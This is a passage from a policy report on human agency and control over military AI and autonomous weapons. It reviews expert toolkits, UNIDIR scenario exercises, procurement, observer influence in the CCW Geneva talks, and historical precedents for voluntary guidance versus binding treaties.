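The team first defined "human agency". People exercise it if they can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in its context, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects the system's use. An officer at the depot who knows that the software ignores playgrounds, but has only ten seconds per target, meets the first condition and fails the second. The team also adopted the IEEE framework's nine stages in a system's life, to look for people and decisions at each stage.

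It then invited experts in politics and ethics, technology, law, military affairs and civil society. Some answered a survey between October 2024 and March 2025. It had eight open questions, including one that asked for the three activities most harmful to human agency. Others gave interviews, with questions adapted to their work. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) explains how the researchers coded the answers and grouped them into eight themes.

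Two workshops followed in May and June 2025, one online and one in Odense, Denmark, with a total of 21 participants. The participants discussed the map and worked through a fictional project to build a swarm of underwater drones. In the project, the drones come across an object they can't identify, and the operator recognises it as harmless. The participants had to decide whether the operator should be able to immediately teach the whole swarm to ignore such objects, or whether the change should be tested first. An immediate change spares the operator from answering the same question repeatedly, but it lets one wrong answer spread through the swarm during a mission.

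The team drafted a toolkit from the survey, interviews and workshops, sent it to the 21 workshop participants and revised it after their comments. The AutoPractices Project published the final version in January 2026, with 54 practices drawn from 49 participants. This review tested whether experts found the draft sensible, but the toolkit does not describe any trial of the practices in an armed force.

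### The main recommendations

Eleven of the 54 practices concern decisions made before development starts, more than for any other stage. Only three concern procurement. Some participants thought the project's definition of agency focused on the moment of use, but most of their answers were about the early stages. One warned that it "might be too late" by the time a force uses the system.

Before anyone writes code, officials should decide where, when and against which types of target a force may use the system, and which tasks don't suit AI. They should also consider whether routine use would erode skills that people will need when the system fails. They should build in more human intervention where the risk is higher.

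Developers should record the gaps in their training data, such as regions the data barely covers. They should involve users in designing the screen and let it present several courses of action without nudging the user towards one. For targeting software, the screen could show which combination of data points led the software to identify something as a target. At the depot these might be parked army lorries, phone signals and a delivery schedule, which an officer could check one by one.

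Testers should check whether people can understand the system as well as whether it works technically. The AutoPractices Project advises buyers not to rely solely on existing test results, even those from allies, or to trust suppliers' claims too much. It also warns that staff may complete a legal and ethical checklist just to get a product delivered. Independent testing should leave open the option of not using the system.

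The recommendations on training cover senior decision-makers and developers as well as operators. People should practise with ambiguous cases and failures, and learn about trusting a system too little or too much. They also need to know how several AI systems can affect one another, and to retrain when an update changes the system they use.

During operations, commanders should use the system only in the conditions its designers planned for. Where the risk is high, they can slow the process down, override the system or have several operators review a target. Forces should also collect data on malfunctions, as airlines do with flight recorders. A system that keeps learning during use needs extra safeguards because its behaviour is harder to predict, and it may eventually differ from the version that passed testing.

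Afterwards, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts should compare what happened with the original risk assessment and recommend whether to keep, update, pause or retire the system. Developers should hear the findings, but someone should check the feedback before it is used to update the software.

Much of this is ordinary good engineering, and the AutoPractices Project acknowledges that armed forces already do many of these things with other equipment. A drafter can use the list to find who could prevent a problem long before an officer has to catch it. But the wording of the practices, such as "appropriate levels of documentation", is often as vague as that of the diplomatic texts.

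The researchers reply that no single solution would suit every force and that the details must depend on local conditions and resources. They suggest that an organisation take stock of its staff and equipment, compare its current practices with the toolkit, choose priorities and then exchange experience with others. This is a fair defence of a general toolkit, but a ministry still has to do the hardest part of the drafting itself.

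### Scenario exercises

A scenario exercise gives experts a set of facts and makes them decide, while an interview can reveal what they think people should do. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran table-top exercises of this kind, and *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, 2023) groups the results into technological, military and legal considerations. UNIDIR then planned a "field manual" of scenarios for states to use themselves, which it announced in its *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026).

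The finished work, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), appeared in mid-2026. Its scenarios are set in two invented wars, one between the states of Alpha and Beta and one between Alpha and an armed group. Separate groups of experts on land, naval and air warfare helped to write and check them. There are 43 scenarios in total, 29 of them in the war between states (UNIDIR, *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, 2026).

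One of them is very similar to the case of the truck-hunting munition. Alpha wants to destroy a supply convoy at a canal bridge before it reaches a more populated area. The convoy includes two armoured vehicles, two military lorries and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries the most valuable cargo, but Alpha doesn't know which. Civilians are using the same road, and cloud will soon make the sensors less effective.

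Participants choose one way of using an autonomous weapon, add their own country's doctrine and discuss what the law requires and what people must control. The organiser then changes the facts. In the favourable version, intelligence has identified the right vehicle and traffic is light. In the adverse version, civilian cars are mixed in with the convoy and electronic interference creates duplicate tracks.

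Two governments that both support "context-appropriate human judgement and control" might agree about the first version and disagree about the second. They would then know the specific point in dispute, such as whether a person must confirm each vehicle. Another scenario includes the question "Does IHL require these tasks to be undertaken by a human?" Participants have to give a legal basis for their answer, whereas delegates in Geneva can avoid the question by agreeing on a phrase.

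A ministry can also derive a specification from a scenario. If its lawyers would accept the attack only when a person can cancel it as the convoy nears the bridge, the munition needs a communications link that survives jamming.

Persi Paoli and colleagues provide questions for users to answer themselves. Governments can then compare their conclusions while keeping their equipment and procedures secret, which partly avoids a problem that makes other comparisons difficult. UNIDIR's consultations in 2024 and 2025 also found that many disagreements over autonomous weapons were much older disagreements about IHL, which autonomy had made more serious, so new wording about machines is unlikely to settle them.

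The method's weakness is that participants don't face the pressure of combat. Officers may describe a more careful procedure than they would follow at the end of a night shift, or assume that a sensor always works. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask the organiser to record every added assumption, which helps identify unrealistic expectations of equipment but doesn't show whether tired officers would follow the procedure they describe. The scenarios also concern autonomous weapons, so a ministry would have to adapt them for software that only advises.

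### Studying what armed forces buy

SIPRI has approached the human role through procurement, in Netta Goussac's October 2025 essay *Responsible Behaviour in Military AI Starts with Responsible Procurement*. The AutoPractices Project cites the essay in advising officials not to let suppliers' priorities displace the objectives a force set earlier.

Purchases are worth studying because they show what a force was prepared to pay for. A researcher with access to the files could follow a requirement from the first request to the delivered product. If officers had asked for a screen that shows the date of every image, the files might show that the ministry left this feature out of the tender, dropped it to meet a deadline or accepted it without a test. A government's speech about human control wouldn't include these details, and an officer who never saw the contract couldn't explain them in an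 interview.

But ministries and companies usually keep such files confidential. A contract also can't show how people used the product afterwards, so a researcher would need to combine the files with interviews or observation.

### Weaknesses of collecting practice

All these methods depend on what armed forces and companies are willing to share. AutoNorms worked from public sources, and the AutoPractices participants spoke in a personal capacity. Someone who knows Lavender's true error rate probably couldn't reveal it in a survey.

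It is also hard to tell whom the 49 participants represent. They came from every inhabited continent, but Nadibaidze explains that the team didn't disclose how many belonged to each professional group because participants might have classified themselves differently. Readers therefore can't tell how many had ever operated a targeting system. About three-quarters agreed to be named in the toolkit. Many of those named are academics or think-tank researchers, though one is Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who once ran Project Maven.

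The field is also small. At least five people, including Goussac, contributed to both AutoPractices and UNIDIR's compendium, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between projects with no contributors in common.

The survey's questions may have influenced its results. Four of the eight were directly about accountability, testing, training and risk assessment, and all four topics became themes in the map. The call for feedback between users and developers is more informative because it was neither in the questions nor among the themes the researchers had expected.

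AutoNorms itself raises an objection. If ordinary practice has lowered the standard of human control, the people who follow that practice seem a strange source for a better one. The researchers answer that they asked which practices would strengthen human agency, not which were most common. They openly assume from the start that it should be strengthened. This deals with the objection, but it also means that the toolkit records what experts recommend. Units may do something quite different, and the recommendations may not work.

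Following a toolkit is also voluntary. The researchers present theirs as a complement to international rules and expect change to be gradual. They also assume that the people involved act in good faith, so the toolkit offers little protection against a commander who decides to tolerate a 10% error rate. The advice on private security guards gained force when governments wrote it into their contracts, and a ministry could write a few of these practices into its own.

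### What would show that a practice works

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether officers catch more errors when the screen shows the data behind each target. It could randomly assign officers to the old screen or the new one, then compare how many planted errors each group catches, as in the test for reviewers.

This practice could backfire. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information made military personnel more willing to approve strikes. If the new screen makes bad proposals look as convincing as good ones, it will do more harm than the old one.

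The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If officers catch 50% of the planted errors with the old screen and 65% with the new one, about 170 planted errors per group would give the ministry an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Seventeen officers per group, each shown ten planted errors, would be enough, though the trial would need somewhat more officers if some are much better at the task than others.

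Practices from the early stages need other evidence, because no ministry will set the limits of a major weapons project at random. A ministry could instead introduce a practice in some projects before others, then compare how often people use the systems outside the planned conditions. For feedback between users and developers, it could measure how many reported faults are corrected and how long that takes.

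Other forces should repeat the trials with their own people, since a display that helps one army's analysts may confuse another's. Ministries will be tempted to announce only the successes, but they should share the failures at least with their allies, who may be about to adopt the same practice.

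## Bringing outside expertise into talks between states

Only states can adopt text in the Geneva talks. International organisations, campaign groups, research institutes and states outside the CCW can take part as observers. They can attend the formal sessions, speak and submit papers, but they cannot block a decision. A researcher who has measured how often officers miss a machine's errors therefore needs a delegate or the Chair to put the result into the text.

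### Ways into the talks

A working paper is the most formal way to propose that sentence. UNODA lists five working papers for the Group's 2026 sessions, none of them from a university or an engineering society. They came from Egypt, Türkiye, the Chair, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association.

The timetable gave outsiders a fair chance to comment on the draft report. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair promised in March to circulate the draft early enough for comments. He circulated it on 7 July, eight weeks before the last session. The ICRC used the time to write two new provisions, on attacks against people and on types of target. It numbered them to fit the draft ("35 bis" and "36(b) bis"), so a sympathetic delegate could propose them without drafting anything.

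Informal consultations can take place earlier, while the Chair is still choosing the wording. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (Varella, 2025) describes an online meeting on 28 May 2025 that both states and observers attended. (Laura Varella follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the peace organisation WILPF.) The campaign group Article 36 defended "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as shorthand for more specific duties, while the US delegation thought a shorthand would only confuse the debate. But both corrected the Chair's background paper for implying that a weapon could apply the rule of proportionality, which only people can do.

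During formal sessions, observers can comment on individual paragraphs. Stop Killer Robots' 4 March statement, *Box IV* (2026), asked delegates to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of the section on a weapon's life cycle. Human Rights Watch had objected to the same words in January. A delegate can easily repeat such a request because it identifies exactly what to cut.

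Advice to delegations is less visible. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces the Chair's draft and adds remarks in red. Article 36 circulated it informally to help delegations prepare their talking points. A small mission whose one disarmament diplomat covers several treaties might have little other specialist advice that week.

Side events let delegates try out ideas without committing their governments. In March 2026, SIPRI and Canada's defence department invited delegates to a briefing on military procurement before the morning session. For the last session, UNIDIR planned four breakfast workshops at 8:30 on scenarios from its compendium.

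Automated Decision Research monitors the talks from outside, recording what states say and publishing the totals, including its count of 76 states that supported negotiations on the elements text. With that figure, supporters could show that they had a majority of CCW parties. The count includes joint statements as well as individual ones. Some of the 26 states added in March 2026 were counted because of a statement by the African Group, which may commit a government to less than a statement of its own.

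### Following proposals through the drafts

The word "identify" is the clearest evidence that outsiders changed the elements text. In May 2025 the draft definition covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. Israel, Singapore and South Korea wanted to add "identify". The United States also argued for it, partly because the shorter definition could cover old contact mines that explode when touched.

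The added word had two meanings, though the change looked harmless. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, recounts that the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and the University of Utrecht explained the problem to delegates that September. Some states took identification to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others seemed to mean developing the profile.

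Whether the truck-hunting munition in the earlier example falls within the definition depends on which meaning of "identify" applies. The munition recognises trucks by itself, but it uses a profile that people wrote. Under the second meaning, it would not "identify" its targets and would fall outside the definition, along with most weapons of its kind. Austria had warned in May that adding the word would leave only one of the Chair's five examples of loitering munitions inside the definition.

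On the last day of the September session, the Chair proposed a solution using language supplied by the ICRC. The draft would include "identify" and explain it in a subparagraph. The December text from the GGE on LAWS includes the word and a subparagraph under which a weapon still meets the definition if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Some observers thought this explanation inadequate, but the Chair still read the final definition as covering such weapons, according to a United Nations transcript.

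This is strong evidence that the ICRC influenced the result, though the result was its second choice. In May it had recommended calling the whole process "selection" and omitting "identify". The academics' effect is harder to isolate because the ICRC had already raised the same ambiguity and several states shared the concern.

An outside proposal can also be dropped during drafting. According to the ICRC, the drafts of May and December 2025 included its preferred limit, which restricted targets to those that are military by nature, but the limit was gone by July 2026. The ICRC asked for it to be restored, without naming the states that had wanted it removed. Human Rights Watch does not mention its return among the positive elements of the adopted report.

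Article 36 had even less success with a smaller change. In 2024 it suggested wording under which human judgement and control should support compliance with international law "including" IHL, rather than "in particular" IHL, so that human rights law would not seem secondary. The December 2025 draft still used "in particular", and the final report mentions only IHL.

#### Where influence cannot be shown

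The text sometimes changed in ways outsiders wanted, though not necessarily because of them. At an online consultation that the Chair held with observers on 28 January 2026, some participants wanted legal reviews to be an obligation instead of a recommendation (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). By September the paragraph on legal reviews used "must", but states had argued about verbs all year, and nothing in the public record connects the change to that meeting.

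Another participant wanted to remove the paragraph that let states keep a few unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures. The Chair explained that the exception came from the treaty banning cluster munitions. The participant replied that the draft included the exception but not the treaty's reporting duties. The Chair deleted the paragraph in September. It would be odd to count this as a success for the observers, because the reason was the dispute over "shall" and the deletion also removed the duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons.

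To check whether its advice works, an organisation could record the exact wording, the date and the delegations that received it, then compare that wording with later drafts. Even identical wording would not prove influence if a state had independently proposed it.

### Advocates, monitors and experts

The organisations that try to influence these texts differ in their aims and in the kind of access they have. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), for example, grew out of the REAIM summits rather than the Geneva talks.

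| Who | Access | Main aim | Best contribution | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Observer with a recognised role in IHL | A treaty that adds to existing law | Legal wording a Chair can use | It has taken a side on the treaty |
| Stop Killer Robots | Observer; coalition of campaign groups | A treaty, negotiated within a year | Pressure on many governments at once | It judges proposals largely by whether they lead to a treaty |
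| Human Rights Watch | Observer | A treaty with strong prohibitions | Legal analysis and a record of what drafts lose | It shares the campaign's aim |
| Automated Decision Research | Campaign's monitoring team | Showing where states stand | Published counts and lists | It belongs to the campaign that uses its figures |
| GC REAIM | Dutch-sponsored commission | Guidance for states and industry | Contact between ministries and several disciplines | Governments commented on its drafts |
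| Technical researchers | Mostly through other organisations | Varies | Tests and error rates | Few take part directly |

The ICRC has more influence than the others because states gave it a role in the Geneva Conventions and it speaks confidentially with armed forces on all sides of a war. It is neutral between armies but takes a position on regulation, and its advocacy paper (ICRC, 2026) calls for a "two-tier" treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all other autonomous weapons.

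This doesn't make its legal advice unreliable. The word "identify" was ambiguous whether or not a delegate wanted a treaty. But a government that opposes a treaty may discount the advice. An adviser can reduce that risk by explaining what a sentence means separately from recommending what to do with it.

Article 36 mixed the two in its 2024 comments. Its notes on individual sentences are useful to any drafter, but in the introduction it urged states to negotiate in a forum where nobody can block progress. It also said agreement on the text was unlikely and predicted that the CCW would not produce a treaty. States agreed on a weaker text two years later, but the CCW has still not started to negotiate a treaty.

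Article 36, Stop Killer Robots and Automated Decision Research also overlap, so a delegate who hears the same point from all three has not received three independent opinions. Elizabeth Minor was a contact for Article 36's comments in 2024 and was head of policy at Stop Killer Robots in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' briefings direct readers to Automated Decision Research. Minor's experience is still valuable in talks that have lasted more than a decade.

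### The Global Commission on military AI

The Dutch foreign ministry launched GC REAIM at the 2023 summit in The Hague, and a think tank in the same city ran its secretariat. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists the South Korean diplomat Byung-se Yun as chair, along with 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers. The commissioners include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh and Yi Zeng, the lawyers Nehal Bhuta and Mary Ellen O'Connell, and Michael Horowitz, who helped run the aircraft-recognition experiments. Jeroen van den Hoven, one of the philosophers behind the "tracking" and "tracing" conditions for control, is also a commissioner. The advisers include Ingvild Bode, Vincent Boulanin and Jessica Dorsey.

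The commission's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start of development and into the organisation that uses it. Its three guiding principles cover compliance with international law, structured design and testing, and support for the people involved. The second principle includes a requirement to engineer AI systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators".

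The word "operators" is a poor choice there because, read literally, it could make the reviewer at the screen responsible for a rushed strike even though a commander decided how many targets the reviewer had to check. The third principle partly corrects this by requiring institutions to provide continuous training and design features that help people understand and oversee a system.

Among its five core recommendations, the commission asks states to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. It says states should identify the points where people can intervene and base their policies on training and rigorous testing. It also wants an expert network to help countries with less capacity, and a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society, which could start from a yearly REAIM meeting.

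The commission's remaining core recommendation on the human role is that states should agree "at a legally binding level" that people keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission then explains that states could pursue this through national policy declarations or an international agreement. A policy declaration would not normally be binding, so the explanation weakens the recommendation.

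GC REAIM's effect on states is hard to establish. The A Coruña summit document, issued five months after the commission's report, left out nuclear weapons. It did recommend training operators before they use a system, as the commission had, but states may have influenced the commission rather than the reverse. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which hosted the three summits, all commented on the commission's draft, as did the British, Kenyan and Singaporean defence ministries. Such comments make the advice more practical for governments but somewhat less independent.

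Experts who advise states can also be advocates. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* introduces Denise Garcia, one of the commissioners, as a representative of the commission and quotes her calling for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The commission's five core recommendations include a binding agreement only on nuclear weapons. Garcia is entitled to go further, but a delegate would need to know whether a recommendation was hers or the commission's.

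Technical researchers have had less influence in the Geneva talks than in this commission, which is a loss for the talks. In September, Russia objected that nobody had explained what "predictability" and "reliability" meant or how states would apply them. Engineers could have offered definitions of both terms and a way to test them.

### Who gets into the room

States do much of the hardest drafting without observers present. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the Group held informal consultations without civil society on two evenings in March 2026. The Group met separately with states and civil society for the three consultations that followed the open meeting of May 2025, and observers did not receive the dates of the two meetings for states.

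An outside lawyer had eight weeks to comment on the July draft but only about a day and a half to comment on the revised draft report that replaced it. The CCW's support unit e-mailed the revision on the Chair's behalf on the morning of 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and the session was due to end the next day, Friday. There was no formal meeting on Friday morning. That evening the Chair read his interpretation of the definition into the public record, then asked the parties to reconvene in another room at 7.30 to finish and adopt the report.

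There is a case for some privacy in these talks, because delegates may be more willing to test a compromise if campaigners won't publish the attempt. But experts can't correct technical mistakes in drafts they haven't seen, and historians will struggle to find out who removed a sentence.

#### Russia's conditions for observers

In November 2026 Russia tried to limit observers in the open meetings too. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that two CCW meetings on existing protocols stalled on 12 and 13 November and ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

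Russia's target was the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. But the conditions would have applied to all other observers. A complaint about an EU speech could have silenced the ICRC, and an engineer who wanted to correct a paragraph discussed in the morning would have had to wait until delegates had finished discussing it.

Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that one delegation would take over the meeting president's powers. The United States also disagreed with Russia, although both opposed a treaty. The United Kingdom objected that making observers speak last would suggest they had nothing useful to contribute.

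The dispute then spread to the Review Conference, where Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Delegates still reached the subject of autonomous weapons that week, but they rewrote the mandate in a closed meeting, according to Løvold. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* reports that states had also held up earlier CCW meetings by blocking observers or refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

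#### Money and geography

Following the talks properly in 2026 meant spending ten days in Geneva, besides preparation and online meetings. An organisation with a permanent office there can send someone just for the discussion of a single paragraph, while a university in Nairobi has to pay for flights and hotels. Comparable budgets for the groups involved are hard to find, but their support visibly differs. GC REAIM had a government sponsor and held meetings in five regions. None of the named hosts of side events in 2026 was an organisation based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though Stop Killer Robots has member groups in all three.

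Among states, the pattern is more mixed. Automated Decision Research names 25 of the countries that spoke most in March 2026. Its list includes Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, India, Mexico, Pakistan and Panama, but no African country. African states helped produce the majority in favour of negotiations through their joint statement, but they took less part in the detailed debate over wording.

At the May 2025 consultation, South Africa distinguished between responsibility for engaging a target and responsibility for authorising a weapon's use, and wanted the text to state both. In the munition example, the officer who launches it would be responsible for engaging the target, and the commander who approved such weapons for that road would be responsible for authorising their use.

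### Did "killer robots" distract from decision support?

Some researchers think software that advises people got too little attention because the debate focused on autonomous weapons for so long. SIPRI notes that governments historically discussed military AI "through the lens of autonomous weapon systems" and began to widen the debate only in 2023. GC REAIM similarly thinks that a narrow focus on such weapons meant the technology's wider military effects were neglected. Neither blames the campaigns against these weapons, but a slogan about killer robots surely made the problem look like a machine with nobody in charge. In Gaza and Iran, the reported problem was often that people approved what software proposed.

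Campaigners can reasonably reply that governments set the Group's mandate, which covers only autonomous weapons. Within that mandate, campaigners did try to address human approval that is only a formality. The July 2024 draft extended the definition to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. The campaign group Article 36 supported the sentence because it would close a loophole, but the sentence was gone by December 2025. It would not have covered software such as Lavender, which is not itself a weapon, but it might have covered a weapon whose operator approves every target without looking.

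Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza, but none of its key recommendations mentions decision-support software. The proposed treaty would probably not have regulated most of the systems used there, though a reader could easily conclude that it would have. The critics are right about this gap, but governments are more responsible for it than the campaign is.

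Another criticism concerns the campaign's idea of success. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that a "ban or bust" discourse hides points on which states already agree. This criticism is unfair to Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, which accepted drafts without their preferred bans as a basis for negotiations. It fits Stop Killer Robots better, since the campaign wrote in August that further discussion in the CCW was "not enough". A more patient campaign would probably not have changed the November result, because Russia refused even the word "negotiate".

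### Useful contributions in 2027

The Group's new two-year mandate starts in 2027. Outside experts can use the 2026 calendar as a guide, though the dates may change. That year, the Chair consulted observers in January, and the Group met in March and early September.

Before the first session, technical researchers could write a two-page working paper on reliability. It could explain that if the truck-hunting munition hits no wrong vehicle in 300 independent, realistic trials, its error rate under those conditions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The paper could propose that commanders receive this figure with a description of the conditions, and include a sentence that could go straight into the draft. A state should submit or co-sponsor the paper so that a new dispute over observers can't keep it out of the talks.

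At that session, UNIDIR could run its canal-bridge scenario with delegations that disagree about control, including the United States and India if they are willing. Each delegation would privately write down what a person must confirm before the attack. The organisers could then give the Chair a list of how the answers differ, without naming governments.

The months between sessions suit slower work. Donors could pay African lawyers and engineers to advise the African Group on the text and attend the second session with its members. Human Rights Watch or a university could publish a side-by-side comparison of each provision's wording in every draft, so that deletions are visible before the last week.

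For the second session, experts should prepare for a revised draft that arrives a day before the session ends. They could agree beforehand with friendly delegations on which words matter most and the shortest acceptable substitute for each. If negotiators are about to delete "predictability", for example, a delegate in a closed meeting could propose that "the commander shall know how the weapon performed in tests".

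States need another forum to discuss decision-support software. The General Assembly's First Committee meets in October, and its agenda extends beyond the CCW's mandate. Academics could help a group of states draft a request that governments report how they test targeting software and its users. A single objection could not block the request, because the committee can vote.

The CCW's parties usually hold their annual meeting in November. Automated Decision Research could prepare for it by asking states about specific measures, such as a time limit on each flight, a way to recall the weapon and a record of who approved the launch. The Group would then know, with a year left, how many of the 70 parties that want negotiations want the same rules.

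## Making guidance and a treaty support each other

While the Geneva group works on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, ministries, standards bodies and groups of states will keep issuing guidance about the human role. Supporters think this guidance prepares the way for a treaty, but critics fear that it gives governments an excuse not to negotiate one.

### Complement or substitute

*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) reports both views from interviews with government representatives from every UN regional group and people from non-governmental organisations. The interviews were confidential, so readers can't match arguments to countries. Some interviewees held that "something is better than nothing", because even an unenforceable political declaration might influence armies now and give diplomats a basis for later rules. Others feared that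 states with modest ambitions would use even a weak agreement to argue that they had done their part. Several warned that governments sometimes treat declarations as "endpoints rather than stepping stones".

In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky argue for guidance, drawing on the political scientist Martha Finnemore's account of how norms develop. In that account, a few promoters propose a norm, enough important states accept it for others to follow, and eventually states comply out of habit. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang (2025) reaches a similar position because he is pessimistic about a comprehensive treaty. He proposes narrow bans, for example on autonomous control of nuclear weapons, together with voluntary technical standards and national rules.

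Campaigners for a treaty are less patient. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark complains that states have settled for more talk while the weapons are already killing civilians. He is criticizing the Geneva talks rather than military directives, but both raise the fear that governments can look busy without accepting any limits. Sweijs and Romansky also describe an objection from people who think existing law is enough and that new norms of any kind draw attention and money away from applying it.

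The critics have some grounds for suspicion, because the United States treats guidance as the alternative to a treaty. According to JURIST, it favoured voluntary norms at the November conference. Norway, however, wants both guidance and a treaty.

Evidence could in principle show whether guidance helps bring about a treaty or substitutes for one. If it helps, states that adopt it would likely become more willing to accept binding rules, and its wording would appear in treaty drafts. If it is a substitute, those states would likely cite it as a reason not to negotiate, and treaty drafts would weaken until they required no more than the guidance does. Researchers would have to follow the same states over time, because governments that volunteer for guidance may already have favoured a treaty.

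There is little evidence so far on how guidance affects support for a treaty. Britain and France both endorsed the third REAIM document, but only France joined the October 2026 call for a strict negotiating mandate. In the General Assembly's First Committee, 161 states voted for the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2024, and support was about the same in October 2026. REAIM's third document came out between those votes, with no obvious loss of support. But none of these votes was on a treaty. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), and the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

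### Four precedents

National measures and a weak international rule preceded the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States suspended exports of these mines in 1992, and Belgium banned them in 1995. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their protocol on mines, but armies could still use anti-personnel mines that deactivated themselves or lay in fenced and marked areas. That October, Canada invited willing states to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. These states negotiated under rules that allowed voting, and refused the exceptions that the United States wanted. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. More than 160 eventually joined, but China, India, Russia and the United States did not.

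The weak protocol therefore didn't prevent a much stronger treaty 19 months later. It may even have helped, by convincing supporters of a ban that they would not get one in the CCW.

Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 drew wide attention to the unexploded bomblets they leave behind. That November, the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo issued a political declaration promising to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They met that deadline, and about 110 states are now parties. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have not joined.

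The Oslo declaration is the best example of a voluntary commitment that led to binding law, and its signatories had promised a treaty by a fixed date. Opposition to a later proposal supports the critics. In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states opposed it, partly because it would have given newer models legal approval, and they evidently believed that a weaker rule could undermine a stronger one.

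Ireland began consultations in 2019 on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, such as the bombing and shelling of towns. More than 80 states endorsed a political declaration in November 2022, including Britain, France and the United States, but not China, India, Israel or Russia. The endorsing states promised to adopt policies that include restricting or refraining from such attacks "as appropriate" when they expect harm to civilians. They have since met in Norway and Costa Rica to discuss how they are carrying out these policies.

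No treaty followed, but the campaign behind the declaration had asked for a declaration rather than a treaty, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence that the declaration took the place of one. The declaration's effect on behaviour is also hard to judge. Russia and Israel, which bombed cities heavily in the following years, had never endorsed it. The United States had endorsed it, but a UN mission attributed the 2026 strike on the school in Minab to US forces. A promise to restrict attacks in towns does little to protect a school that the attacker's records wrongly list as a military site.

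In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, among them China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. One is that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denied carrying out.

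All UN members have since reaffirmed the norms, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum to discuss them. There is still no treaty on how states may behave in cyberspace, as the UN convention of 2024 deals with cybercrime. Russia has called for a binding treaty, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law and the voluntary norms. This case comes closest to guidance serving as a substitute for a treaty. But Western governments also feared that Russia's proposals would help states control information, so they would probably have opposed them even without the norms.

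Binding law followed in the two cases where a group of governments set a deadline and was prepared to go ahead without the major powers. Whether guidance already existed seems to have mattered less. Four cases are too few to prove this, and the two successful treaties dealt with objects that inspectors could count and destroy, which most rules on the human role do not.

Some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees thought that states would not act on autonomous weapons until there was a disaster like the one in Lebanon. Minab is the obvious candidate from 2026, but the software reportedly involved there only gave people advice.

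### Treaty routes after November 2026

Supporters of binding rules have three main routes. The times in the table for the second and third come from earlier treaties and are only a rough guide.

| Route | Who has to agree | Major military powers | Likely strength | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CCW protocol | Every party | Take part, and can each block it | Low, unless Russia and the United States change position | Late 2028 at the earliest under the current mandate |
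| Treaty through the General Assembly | A voting majority | Can take part, and can lose the vote | Moderate to high | Under seven months for the nuclear weapons ban, over six years for the Arms Trade Treaty |
| Separate treaty | The states that choose to take part | Probably stay away | High | 14 months for landmines, 21 for cluster munitions |

#### Staying in the CCW

Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees valued the CCW because it has accumulated expertise and because the states most likely to use autonomous weapons attend its meetings. Some expected a treaty to take another decade.

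A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and takes effect six months after 20 have done so. Russia could therefore allow a protocol to be adopted and never join it. It has little reason to allow one, since other governments could still judge Russian weapons by the protocol's standard. But because joining is optional, adopting a protocol would not guarantee that the major powers were bound.

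#### Going to the General Assembly

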